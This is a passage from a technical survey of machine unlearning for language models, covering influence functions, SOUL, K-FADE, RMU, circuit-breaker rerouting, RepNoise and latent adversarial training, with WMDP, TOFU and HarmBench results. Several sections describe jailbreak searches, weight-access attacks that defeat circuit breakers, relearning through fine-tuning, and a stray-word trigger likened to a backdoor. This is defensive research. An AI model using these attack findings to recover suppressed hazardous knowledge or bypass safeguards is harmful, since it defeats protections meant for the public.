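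The other obstacle is computation. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of weights, and for seven billion weights the matrix has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Koh and Liang used an iterative method that avoids the inversion, but its estimates tend to be inaccurate. According to *IMU* (2025), an extensive study of deep networks found that influence estimates often poorly predict the effects of retraining, and that their accuracy varies with the network's depth and width.

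### SOUL: many small second-order steps

*SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the one-step influence update on a language model and found that it did almost nothing. The test used the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU), a benchmark in which developers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about invented authors, then try to make it unlearn some of those authors (the forget set). The Llama-2 model with seven billion parameters correctly answered 85.25% of questions about the forget set before the update and 84.25% afterwards.

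Their remedy was to replace the single jump with many small steps. The influence update has the same form as a step of Newton's method, which minimises a function by dividing its slope by its curvature, so an iterative second-order optimiser could take its place. SOUL (second-order unlearning) uses one called Sophia, which keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, one number per weight:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_t}{\max(\gamma h_t, \epsilon)},\, 1\right)$$

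Here $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $h_t$ is a running average of the estimated curvature, and $\eta$, $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ are constants. Weights along which the loss curves sharply get smaller steps. Clipping caps the ratio at 1 so a weight with almost no curvature does not move too far. For text in the forget set, SOUL flips the sign to increase the loss.

Because SOUL changes only the optimiser, it works with different forget losses. Jia and colleagues compared it with AdamW, a standard first-order optimiser, on TOFU:

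| Forget loss | Optimiser | Accuracy on forget-set authors | Accuracy on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | AdamW | 72.75% | 76.50% |
| Gradient difference | SOUL | 10.25% | 72.25% |
| Training on answers such as "I'm not sure" | AdamW | 37.00% | 82.75% |
| Training on answers such as "I'm not sure" | SOUL | 28.75% | 82.75% |
| NPO | AdamW | 16.00% | 80.75% |
| NPO | SOUL | 16.00% | 81.25% |

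The size of the benefit depends heavily on the loss. Gradient difference hardly works with AdamW but does work with SOUL, while NPO's accuracy is almost the same with either. The gradient-difference runs also weighted the retain loss differently (0.3 with AdamW and 2 with SOUL, each chosen by a search over settings), so the optimiser may not explain the whole improvement. The second-order steps add little time, because Sophia estimates the curvature by squaring gradients that training has to compute anyway. Every run took between 30 and 35 minutes. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) later used Sophia for the second phase of an unlearning system, to erase what remained of the forget set.

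SOUL uses curvature mainly to regulate the step size. It takes the curvature from the loss it is optimising, which covers both forget and retain text, so the curvature does not measure how much a change would disturb the model's other outputs.

### Deriving the Gauss-Newton step

K-FADE, the method of McKinney and colleagues, measures that disturbance. Let $d$ be a change to all the model's weights, and let $g = -\nabla \ell_f(\theta)$ be the direction in which the forget loss falls fastest. Unlike the gradient at a single layer's output, $g$ has one entry for every weight. For small $d$, the progress in forgetting is approximately $g^\top d$.

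The damage needs a second-order approximation, because its slope is zero. The change $d$ moves the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into next-token probabilities, by about $Jd$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The average divergence on the retain set is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+d})\big] \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top G\, d, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big) J\big]$$

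with $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Its middle factor measures how unevenly the change moves the logits of plausible tokens. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predictions alone and costs nothing, while raising one likely token relative to another costs a good deal.

For a training loss, $G$ only approximates the Hessian. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) writes the Hessian as $G$ plus a remainder, which comes from the network's own curvature and can be negative. The remainder is multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. For a divergence measured from the model's own predictions, this slope is zero at the starting point, so $G$ is the exact Hessian there. $G$ also can't be negative, because the divergence is never negative.

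The developer wants as much forgetting as possible for a given amount of damage, and so maximises

$$g^\top d - \frac{\gamma}{2}\, d^\top G\, d$$

where $\gamma$ is the price of damage. Setting the derivative to zero gives $g = \gamma G d$, and therefore

$$d = \frac{1}{\gamma}\, G^{-1} g$$

The result has the same form as the influence update, with $G$ in place of $H$, but the derivation from outputs requires only that the step be small. The model need not have reached a minimum in training, and the developer need not know which training examples taught it the harmful facts.

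Take a model with two weights, where $G = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ and $g = (3, 1)$. The first weight is the more effective one for forgetting, but other outputs are a hundred times as sensitive to it. Scale each step so that its first-order gain $g^\top d$ is 1. The plain gradient step is $d = (0.3, 0.1)$, and its cost is

$$\tfrac12\,(100 \times 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 4.505$$

The Gauss-Newton direction is $G^{-1}g = (0.03, 1)$, which scales to $d \approx (0.028, 0.917)$, and its cost is

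$$\tfrac12 \cdot \frac{1}{g^\top G^{-1} g} = \frac{1}{2 \times 1.09} \approx 0.459$$

The Gauss-Newton step makes the same progress as the plain step with about a tenth of the damage. It gets 92% of its gain from the insensitive weight. It is also nearly three times as long as the plain step, so distance in weight space is a poor guide to damage.

Curvature helps only when some effective changes to the weights do less damage than others. If $G$ were a multiple of the identity, the two steps would point the same way. If $g$ were $(3, 0)$, the only useful change would be to the sensitive weight, and a gain of 1 would do about 5.6 of damage with either method. Curvature cannot separate harmful knowledge from harmless knowledge when every change that removes the harmful knowledge also disturbs the harmless knowledge.

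### Damping

In a real model $G$ is close to singular, so many directions appear to cost almost nothing. Dividing by a tiny curvature produces an enormous step. With a gradient of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.000001, the step has length 10,000, far outside the region where the quadratic approximation means anything. McKinney and colleagues therefore use

$$d \propto (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$$

The constant $\lambda$, called damping, adds the same small amount to the curvature of every direction. In the example, setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 brings the step down to about 1. This is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared distance that the weights move. Too much damping makes the differences in curvature between directions negligible, so the update approaches ordinary gradient ascent.

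Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?* that near-singular Hessians seriously degrade this kind of unlearning, in both language models and smaller networks. They replace damping with cubic regularisation, which penalises the cube of the step length, so it hardly affects short steps but strongly restrains long ones. They report that a version that scales to language models performs comparably to the best existing methods, including when unlearning requests arrive one after another.

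### How K-FAC makes the matrix small enough

$G$ is as large as the Hessian, and a diagonal estimate throws away too much of it. Suppose two weights affect the outputs in nearly the same way, so that

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising both weights by 1 increases the loss on retained data by 1.9, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 increases it by only 0.1, because their effects nearly cancel. A diagonal approximation keeps only the Hessian's two diagonal entries, both equal to 1, so it predicts an increase of 1 for either change and cannot identify the less damaging one.

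Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps many of these interactions within each layer. Recall that the gradient for a layer's weight matrix $W$ on one token is the outer product of the activation $a$ with the gradient at the layer's output. Call that output gradient $b$. To compute it, K-FAC samples a next token from the model's own predictions and differentiates the log-probability of that token. The part of $G$ that belongs to $W$ is then

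$$G_W = \mathbb{E}\big[a a^\top \otimes b\, b^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[b\, b^\top] = A \otimes S$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. $A$ is the (uncentred) covariance of the layer's activations on the retain set, and $S$ is the corresponding covariance of its output gradients. The approximation makes two assumptions: that weights in different layers do not interact, and that $a$ and $b$ are independent. In return, inverting the large matrix only requires inverting the two small ones, and the Gauss-Newton step for the layer becomes

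$$\Delta W \propto S^{-1}\, (-\nabla_W \ell_f)\, A^{-1}$$

Multiplying by $A^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of the update that respond to activations common in retain text, much as some activation-space methods do by projection. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the parts that change the layer's output in ways that strongly affect the model's predictions.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, typical of a model with seven billion parameters, $G_W$ would have about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ entries and take up nearly 14 petabytes at four bytes each. The two factors together have 222 million entries and take up about 0.9 gigabytes. This is still almost four times the number of weights in the layer, but the ratio stays roughly constant as models grow. *CrispEdit* (2026) relies on the same saving for the related task of changing particular facts in a model, and projects each edit onto low-curvature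 directions.

K-FAC's independence assumption often gets the curvature wrong. Suppose that along some direction the squared activation is 4 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest, and the same holds for the squared output gradient. K-FAC multiplies the two averages, which are both 2, and gets a curvature of 4. The true curvature is 0 if the two are never nonzero on the same token, and 8 if they are always nonzero together.

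Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) repairs this by making another pass over the data to measure the average squared gradient along each direction that K-FAC found. It cannot correct the directions themselves, and it stores one additional number per weight.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared these approximations on small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. More accurate curvature consistently gave better influence estimates, and most of the error came from K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. Results from networks this small are weak evidence about large language models, but EK-FAC does scale to them. Researchers had already used it in 2023 to compute influence functions for a model with 52 billion parameters.

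### What the flat directions contain

Using curvature to limit damage assumes that the knowledge we want to remove can be reached through directions that other text hardly uses. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) offers some support. It splits weight matrices into components along the directions that K-FAC finds. Many texts share the high-curvature components, while a component that matters for only a few texts has low average curvature. Editing models on this basis suppressed memorised text better than a strong method trained specifically to remove it, without using examples of what to forget.

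The same averaging also makes an ability look flat if few retain texts use it, so damage to it appears negligible. The paper found that logical reasoning, recall of facts and arithmetic depend to different degrees on high- and low-curvature components. It cautions that some rarely used components may hold precise and sophisticated structure. A developer who wants to protect a rare skill has to include examples of it in the retain set.

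### K-FADE on hazardous knowledge

K-FADE (short for K-FAC for Distribution Erasure) divides the forget set into as many parts as it will take steps. Each step fits the K-FAC or EK-FAC factors on the retain set at the current weights, averages the gradient $g$ over one part of the forget set, and computes $r = \tilde G^{-1} g$ with the damped estimate $\tilde G$. It then updates the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{g^\top r}}\, r$$

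The square root makes the predicted divergence about the same for every step, regardless of the gradient's size, so the same value of $\alpha$ can be used throughout. Each step measures divergence from the current model, so nothing in the later steps moves the model back towards the original. Damage can therefore grow faster than the number of steps. Four steps in the same direction would produce about 16 times the divergence of one.

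For hazardous knowledge, McKinney and colleagues also changed the forget loss. Under gradient ascent on the usual loss, the gradient with respect to a token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. At $p = 0.99$, the gradient is only a hundredth of its maximum. K-FADE instead raises $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, whose gradient with respect to that logit is the same for any $p$.

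They applied eight steps to Zephyr-7B, four for biology and four for cybersecurity, changing only the MLP weights in layers 3 to 6. The retain set for biology was 4,000 passages of Wikipedia. For cybersecurity they added 4,000 passages of harmless text on computing. The whole experiment ran on one H100 graphics processor.

They compared the result with two released models. One used RMU, which disrupts activations on hazardous text. The other used Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains the model to produce harmless, coherent text when an unwanted topic comes up. ELM also penalises changes in the model's outputs on retain text, but it uses ordinary gradients instead of curvature.

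| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Fluency (out of 10) | Output change (KL per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three suppress the WMDP answers equally well, within the margin of error. K-FADE's advantage is in the last column, the divergence on everyday instructions. The comparison favors K-FADE, which is designed to limit this kind of quantity. But its curvature was fitted on Wikipedia and computing text, not on the instructions, so the protection carries over to a different kind of text.

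The average does not show how severe the damage was on some topics. McKinney and colleagues examined the answers that had changed most and found that, after K-FADE, the model produced gibberish when asked a school biology question about how a virus enters a host cell. K-FADE's worst failures clustered around cell biology, virology and genetics. RMU failed in a similar way on summaries of texts about smallpox and Ebola, and ELM on simple programs in C. McKinney and colleagues attribute K-FADE's pattern to its forget set of virology papers. The choice of retain set may also have contributed, since it included harmless text from the same field for the cybersecurity steps but not for the biology steps.

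### Matching a model that never learned the facts

WMDP scores only show that a model stopped giving the right answers. TOFU permits a stricter test, because its facts come from fine-tuning and a developer can train a reference model without them with little compute. The benchmark's forget quality is the $p$-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with this reference on questions about the forgotten authors. A value near 1 means that the test detects no difference between the two models. Model utility combines nine scores that cover the fictional authors the model should still know, real authors and general facts.

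McKinney and colleagues took a single K-FAC step on Llama-2-7B. For a forget set of 10% of the authors, the results were:

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Answer overlap, forgotten authors | Answer overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SimNPO (a simplified NPO) | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
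| SOUL with gradient difference | $6 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

With 5% of the authors to forget, K-FADE scored 0.87 for forget quality and SimNPO 0.63.

SOUL's score differs from the perfect 1.00 that Jia and colleagues reported for the same forget loss because they defined forget quality differently. They used one minus a $p$-value, so a higher number meant a greater difference between the model's behaviour on forgotten and retained authors. Under that definition, a model can score well by producing nonsense about the forgotten authors. When asked about one, the SOUL model printed strings of brackets or Cyrillic characters, whereas a model not trained on that author would invent a plausible answer. The breakdown also appears in the overlap column, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording a model reproduces. SOUL scores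 0.02, far below the 0.41 of a model trained without the authors, which earns its score mostly by phrasing wrong answers in the expected way.

K-FADE comes much closer to the reference model, though its output also sometimes breaks down into repeated fragments of a name. It loses more knowledge about the retained authors than the utility score suggests, with overlap falling to 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the reference model. These authors are invented people from the same dataset, described in the same style, so knowledge about them is probably the hardest to protect.

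### Does better curvature make the difference?

K-FADE differs from SOUL in its loss, number of steps and choice of layers, so we cannot tell from those results how much the curvature estimate matters. McKinney and colleagues tested this separately on Phi-1.5, a small language model. They took one step on the 10% TOFU task with each of four curvature estimates: the identity matrix (no curvature), a diagonal, K-FAC and EK-FAC.

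K-FAC and EK-FAC achieved far more forgetting than the diagonal estimate for the same divergence on the retain set. The diagonal estimate could eventually reach high forget quality, but only by doing much more harm to the rest of the model. This comparison is the best evidence for the approach because it changes only the curvature estimate. Fitting the curvature on the forget set as well as the retain set also increased the damage, as the example with the averages would suggest.

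The eigenvalue correction made little difference here, which is surprising given how much it mattered for influence estimates in *Better Hessians Matter*. The reason may be that an influence estimate has to get the size of an effect right, whereas unlearning may only need a roughly correct ranking of directions by how much damage a change along them does.

Fitting the full EK-FAC estimate took about as long as retraining the model on TOFU's fine-tuning data. K-FAC, or EK-FAC with fewer retain examples, performed almost as well and was faster, with a speed comparable to SimNPO's. Retraining is unusually quick on TOFU because it only means repeating a short fine-tuning run. For knowledge learned in pretraining, it would mean repeating pretraining. Once the developer has the factors, trying another step size or damping value takes almost no extra compute, and the developer can reuse the factors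 for later unlearning requests.

In tests on models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the time to fit the factors grew roughly in proportion to model size. The main exception was the eigendecomposition, which requires computation that grows with the cube of a layer's width. It took less time for the 14-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter one, which has fewer but wider layers.

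### After fine-tuning

K-FADE's unlearning does not survive fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned the three unlearned Zephyr models for 200 steps on a small part of the forget set, on harmless biology papers, or on Wikipedia. The models regained nearly all their WMDP biology performance. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia alone returned the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE held up best against Wikipedia, but not against the biology texts, and its developers say it does not protect open-weight models.

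The derivation may explain this pattern. K-FADE changes the weights in directions that have little effect on the model's outputs for Wikipedia text, so further training on Wikipedia should do little to reverse the changes. Training on biology text does push the weights along those directions, and nothing in the objective prevents this. K-FADE uses curvature only to protect other outputs, though other researchers have proposed raising curvature to slow relearning. The objective also covers only outputs, so if hiding a fact disturbs other outputs less than erasing it, the Gauss-Newton step will favour hiding it.

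For a developer who keeps control of the weights, there is an inexpensive repair. The developer stores the difference between the unlearned model and the original, and adds it to any version that someone has since fine-tuned:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

Adding the stored update to a fine-tuned model takes one addition per weight. In the experiments, this lowered WMDP biology accuracy again, even in models fine-tuned directly on the forget set. K-FADE's stored update worked considerably better than those of RMU and ELM, but it recovered only part of the original unlearning. A company that sells fine-tuning can still add the update to each customer's model with far less computation than repeating the whole procedure would take.

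## Disrupting activations on harmful text: misdirection, rerouting and noise

K-FADE works back from the model's outputs to its weights, whereas activation-space methods start in the middle of the network. A model can express the same fact as a letter in a multiple-choice test, a sentence in a chat or one step of a long plan, and a method that makes particular texts less probable may not affect the other forms. In every case, though, the model first has to compute activations that represent the topic. If training disrupts those activations on hazardous text, every answer that depends on them should fail. The developer doesn't need to list bad answers or decide what the model should write instead.

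### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues designed RMU around this idea. The developer picks one layer and keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activation at that layer for token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ the frozen copy's activation for the same token. Before training, the developer draws a random vector $u$ of length 1, which then stays fixed. The two losses are

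$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|_2^2\right], \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\|_2^2\right]$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in a text, and training minimises $\ell_f + \lambda \ell_r$. The forget loss pulls every token of hazardous text towards the same point $cu$, regardless of what the text is about. The retain loss holds the activations on harmless text near their old values.

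In the first version of the method, Li and colleagues steered activations on hazardous text towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. The method worked because it made the activations much longer, and later layers have trouble processing such long vectors. Li and colleagues found that the direction wasn't responsible for the results and replaced it with a random one.

The random vectors are less varied than the name suggests, though. Their entries lie between 0 and 1 before rescaling, so none is negative. In a model with thousands of dimensions, any two of them have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

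RMU trains only the MLP weights in the chosen layer and the two before it. The loss depends on nothing beyond the chosen layer, so the computation can stop there. Li and colleagues chose layer 7 of 32 for Zephyr-7B and layer 15 for the larger Yi-34B. They searched over runs of 150 to 500 updates, whereas TAR simulates 48,000 steps of fine-tuning. To unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, RMU alternates between the two forget sets. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

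Each cell below gives the score before and after RMU:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Conversation score (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

These results support the case for working on activations. The biology forget set contained the papers behind the WMDP questions but not the questions themselves, so the loss of knowledge carried over to a format the training never used. Zephyr's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%, so RMU had not simply made the model worse at hard science questions.

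RMU outperformed the three baselines it was compared with, but two of them came from image classification and were easy to beat. The best baseline on biology lowered Zephyr's score only to 43.8%, and Zephyr's conversation score fell to 1.43. ELM and K-FADE have since matched RMU on WMDP, and K-FADE changed the model's everyday outputs only about half as much as RMU did.

The damage to neighbouring subjects was also severe. Zephyr's score on the virology part of MMLU fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, no better than guessing, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. College biology fell by only about five points. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts to protect these subjects, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia as the retain set, because training on text from the same field tended to restore the hazardous knowledge. Any method that separates harmful from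 harmless text by their activations faces this problem. Where harmless and hazardous virology produce similar activations, the two losses push the same vectors in opposite directions.

### How long the target vector should be

Li and colleagues set the scale $c$ by hand. They used 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the other two models. To see why the value matters, expand the forget loss for one token:

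$$\|h - cu\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + c^2 - 2c\,(h \cdot u)$$

If an activation of length 65 starts at right angles to $u$ and $c = 6.5$, the activation's own length contributes 4,225 to the loss, or 99%, and the missing component along $u$ contributes about 42. Training can then reduce the loss quickly just by shortening the vector, but a shorter vector in the same direction still carries the same information. With $c = 300$, the missing component accounts for about 96% of the loss, so training has to move the activation along $u$.

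Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found that the forget loss fails to converge when activations are longer than the scale $c$. A transformer layer adds its output to a running vector, which tends to grow with depth, so a scale that suits an early layer is too small for a later one. They also added a fixed noise vector to an activation and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. The outputs of deeper layers changed less, so unlearning there needs a larger disturbance to have the same effect.

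Their adaptive version replaces the constant with a multiple of the activation's original length:

$$c(x) = \beta\,\|h_0(x)\|$$

They report that this makes unlearning effective at most layers and adds no computation. At layer 7 of Zephyr, where the hand-picked scale already worked, the adaptive version seems to make no difference. In a later comparison, both versions scored between 28% and 29% on WMDP and about 57% on MMLU. The adaptive version is therefore mainly convenient for developers who want to use another layer or a new model, though they still have to choose $\beta$. RMU and its adaptive version remain standard starting points, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on both.

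The same analysis helps explain why RMU models write nonsense. Suppose training succeeds, so that every hazardous token has the activation $cu + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error. If $g$ stands for the remaining layers, $J$ for their derivatives at $cu$, and $W_U$ for the matrix that produces the logits, then

$$\text{logits} \approx W_U\, g(cu) + W_U J \epsilon$$

The first term is the same for every hazardous text, so it cannot contain the answer to any particular question. Dang, Pham and colleagues treat $\epsilon$ as random, which makes the second term noise and the model's prediction of every word uncertain. In a real model, $\epsilon$ depends on the text, and any remaining differences between texts can still encode facts. This may explain why the RMU model that Fan and colleagues tested stated the correct fact in 16% of its free-form answers.

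The flattened activations also make it harder to search automatically for a jailbreak, since small changes to the prompt hardly affect the output. Li and colleagues tried such a search on Yi-34B with two questions. The search jailbroke the original model within 50 steps, while the RMU model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Two questions are very little evidence, and other researchers have since jailbroken RMU models. Li and colleagues also suggested that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers.

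### Rerouting: right angles instead of a target

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, objected that RMU's scale takes a lot of tuning and that a random target is unnecessary. Their method, representation rerouting, only requires the new activation on harmful text to be at right angles to the old one:

$$\ell_f = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h_\theta \cdot h_0}{\|h_\theta\|\,\|h_0\|}\right)$$

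The fraction is the cosine similarity, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the rerouting loss stops changing the activations once the angle between the vectors reaches 90 degrees. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so the loss doesn't need $c$. The retain loss is again the distance between old and new activations on harmless text. In the paper's version, the weight on the rerouting loss falls by half during training, while the weight on the retain loss rises from zero to the same level. Training updates only small low-rank modules attached to the model.

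Zou and colleagues call the general approach circuit breaking, because the model's own computation is supposed to break down as it begins a harmful answer. They therefore trained on harmful answers instead of scientific papers. For models with refusal training, they deleted the users' requests and kept only the answers, because a model that saw the request might have been preparing to refuse, and training would then have disrupted the refusal.

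Rerouting depends on the activations behind a harmful answer being much the same however the user obtained it. If they are, developers don't have to anticipate particular attacks, as they do with TAR. To test this, Zou and colleagues sent models the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, both on their own and with each of nine kinds of attack. Averaged over the ten conditions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 38.1% of requests before rerouting and 3.8% afterwards. Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for a Mistral model trained against one specific attack. Conversation scores barely changed. The developers didn't train on the attacks, but they did use some HarmBench attack cases to choose their settings.

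*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later reported a 100% success rate for a modified version of one of these attacks, which requires access to the weights. The original figures may therefore overstate the protection.

Compliance rates also don't measure whether a model has lost any knowledge, and even a rerouting loss of zero doesn't guarantee that it has. If activations had only two entries, for example, training could turn each one from $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. Every new vector would be at right angles to the old one, so the loss would be zero, even though the activations still held the same information. Later layers couldn't use the rotated vectors, but a small change to the model could rotate them back and restore the originals. RMU's forget loss is stricter in this respect, because it reaches zero only when all hazardous tokens share a single activation.

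### Noise throughout the network

*Representation Noising* (2024) directly addresses the adversary who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them. Its method, RepNoise, pushes activations on harmful text towards random directions. If $Z$ stands for the activations and $Y$ for the harmful text, the aim is to reduce the mutual information $I(Z; Y)$. Information that has gone at one layer cannot reappear at the next, since for any function $g$ that the later layers compute,

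$$I(g(Z); Y) \le I(Z; Y)$$

An adversary who fine-tuned only the later layers would then have no usable information about the harmful text to train on, but they could also fine-tune the earlier layers, which receive the text intact. RepNoise therefore applies the suppression to layers throughout the model, whereas RMU changes three layers.

This mutual information concerns the activations, while the one in Deeb and Roger's definition of removal concerns the weights. Activations can hold no information about a text while the weights still contain what the model learned from it, for example if a few early layers produce the noise and the rest are unchanged.

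RepNoise also has a narrower goal than its reasoning suggests. The paper claims only to defend against fine-tuning on the same kind of harmful text that the developer trained against. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that defences built in at this stage may all be weak against attackers who adapt to them.

### Worst-case changes to activations

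RMU, rerouting and RepNoise all change activations permanently. Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes them only while it trains the model. The developer splits the model at some layer into a first part $f_\theta$, which turns text into activations, and a second part $g_\theta$, which turns activations into an output. In the targeted form described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), a simulated adversary adds whatever vector $\delta$ of limited length makes an undesirable answer $\tilde y$ most likely, and the developer trains the model to give the desirable answer $y$ anyway:

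$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad \delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde y_i\big)$$

A few gradient steps find an approximate $\delta_i$ for each example. The method assumes that a small change to the activations can trigger harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts don't, and that training can then suppress it.

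LAT gives some of the same protection as sharpness-aware minimisation. If someone changes the weights in the first part of the model, the change affects the second part only by shifting the activations it receives. If that shift is shorter than $\varepsilon$, training against the worst-case shift already covers it on the texts in the training set, whatever kind of fine-tuning produced it. This protection doesn't cover larger shifts or changes to the weights in the second part.

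Targeted LAT usually needs a good and a bad answer for each prompt, so it loses one of the main advantages of working on activations, which is not needing such pairs. Rerouting appears to give some protection against adversarial changes to activations without training against them. When Zou and colleagues attacked Llama-3 by altering its activations directly, the original model complied 91.2% of the time and the rerouted model 8.7%.

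### A switch set off by a word

RMU trains a model to produce abnormal activations on hazardous text and to behave normally on other text. The easiest way to do both may be to react to a few telltale words. The model would then have learned when to disrupt its activations, and its hazardous knowledge could still be intact.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, tested for this with ordinary MMLU questions. In each question they replaced one of the wrong answers with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in the WMDP forget set. The right answer was still there and the question was still harmless. The new option is usually absurd, which if anything makes the question easier, and the original Zephyr-7B did slightly better than before. The unlearned versions did much worse:

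| Model | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the added term | The same, after training with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% | – |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| NPO with a KL retain loss | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |

A single irrelevant term lowers RMU's score by nearly ten points and adaptive RMU's by more than thirteen. Dang, Hoang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a trigger that an attacker plants in a model through poisoned training data. In their comparison, the forget set acts as the poisoned data, and the model learns to link the forget set's vocabulary with the meaningless target. They conclude that current methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

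The experiment shows only that the disruption is tied to words and spreads to questions it should not affect. A model that had lost its knowledge of virology could have the same fault. Relearning gives better evidence that the knowledge is still there, because fine-tuning on cybersecurity text alone also restored knowledge of biology. The fault is not unique to activation-space methods, since the accuracy of the NPO model, which was trained only on outputs, fell almost to chance.

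Accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as the scale $c$ or $\beta$ increased. Adaptive RMU's main advantage was that it could unlearn at any layer, but deeper layers need larger values, which tend to lower this accuracy. Dang, Hoang and colleagues therefore recommend early layers.

Their remedy is to add random noise to the targets in the retain loss. For a harmless text, RMU trains the activation towards its old value $h_0$. Random noise augmentation (RNA) trains it towards $h_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with variance $\nu$ in each of the $d$ dimensions. It isn't obvious why this should help. Averaged over the noise, the loss is

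$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\, \|h_\theta - (h_0 + \delta)\|^2 = \|h_\theta - h_0\|^2 + \nu d$$

which differs from the old loss only by a constant, so the best possible activations have not changed. The benefit must come from the randomness of the individual updates. Dang, Hoang and colleagues suggest that the noise moves training towards flatter regions, where a disturbance from a stray word has less effect.

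RNA recovered five points for RMU and thirteen for adaptive RMU, bringing the latter almost back to its normal score (last column of the table). Scores on MMLU without the added term changed by at most half a point, but WMDP scores rose by one or two points, so the noise slightly weakens the unlearning. Weight decay and dropout, two common ways to prevent overfitting, recovered about two points for RMU but made adaptive RMU worse.

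The theory behind RNA promises much less than these results. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that the noise cancels the effect of the stray word is approximately

$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1 + r}\right)$$

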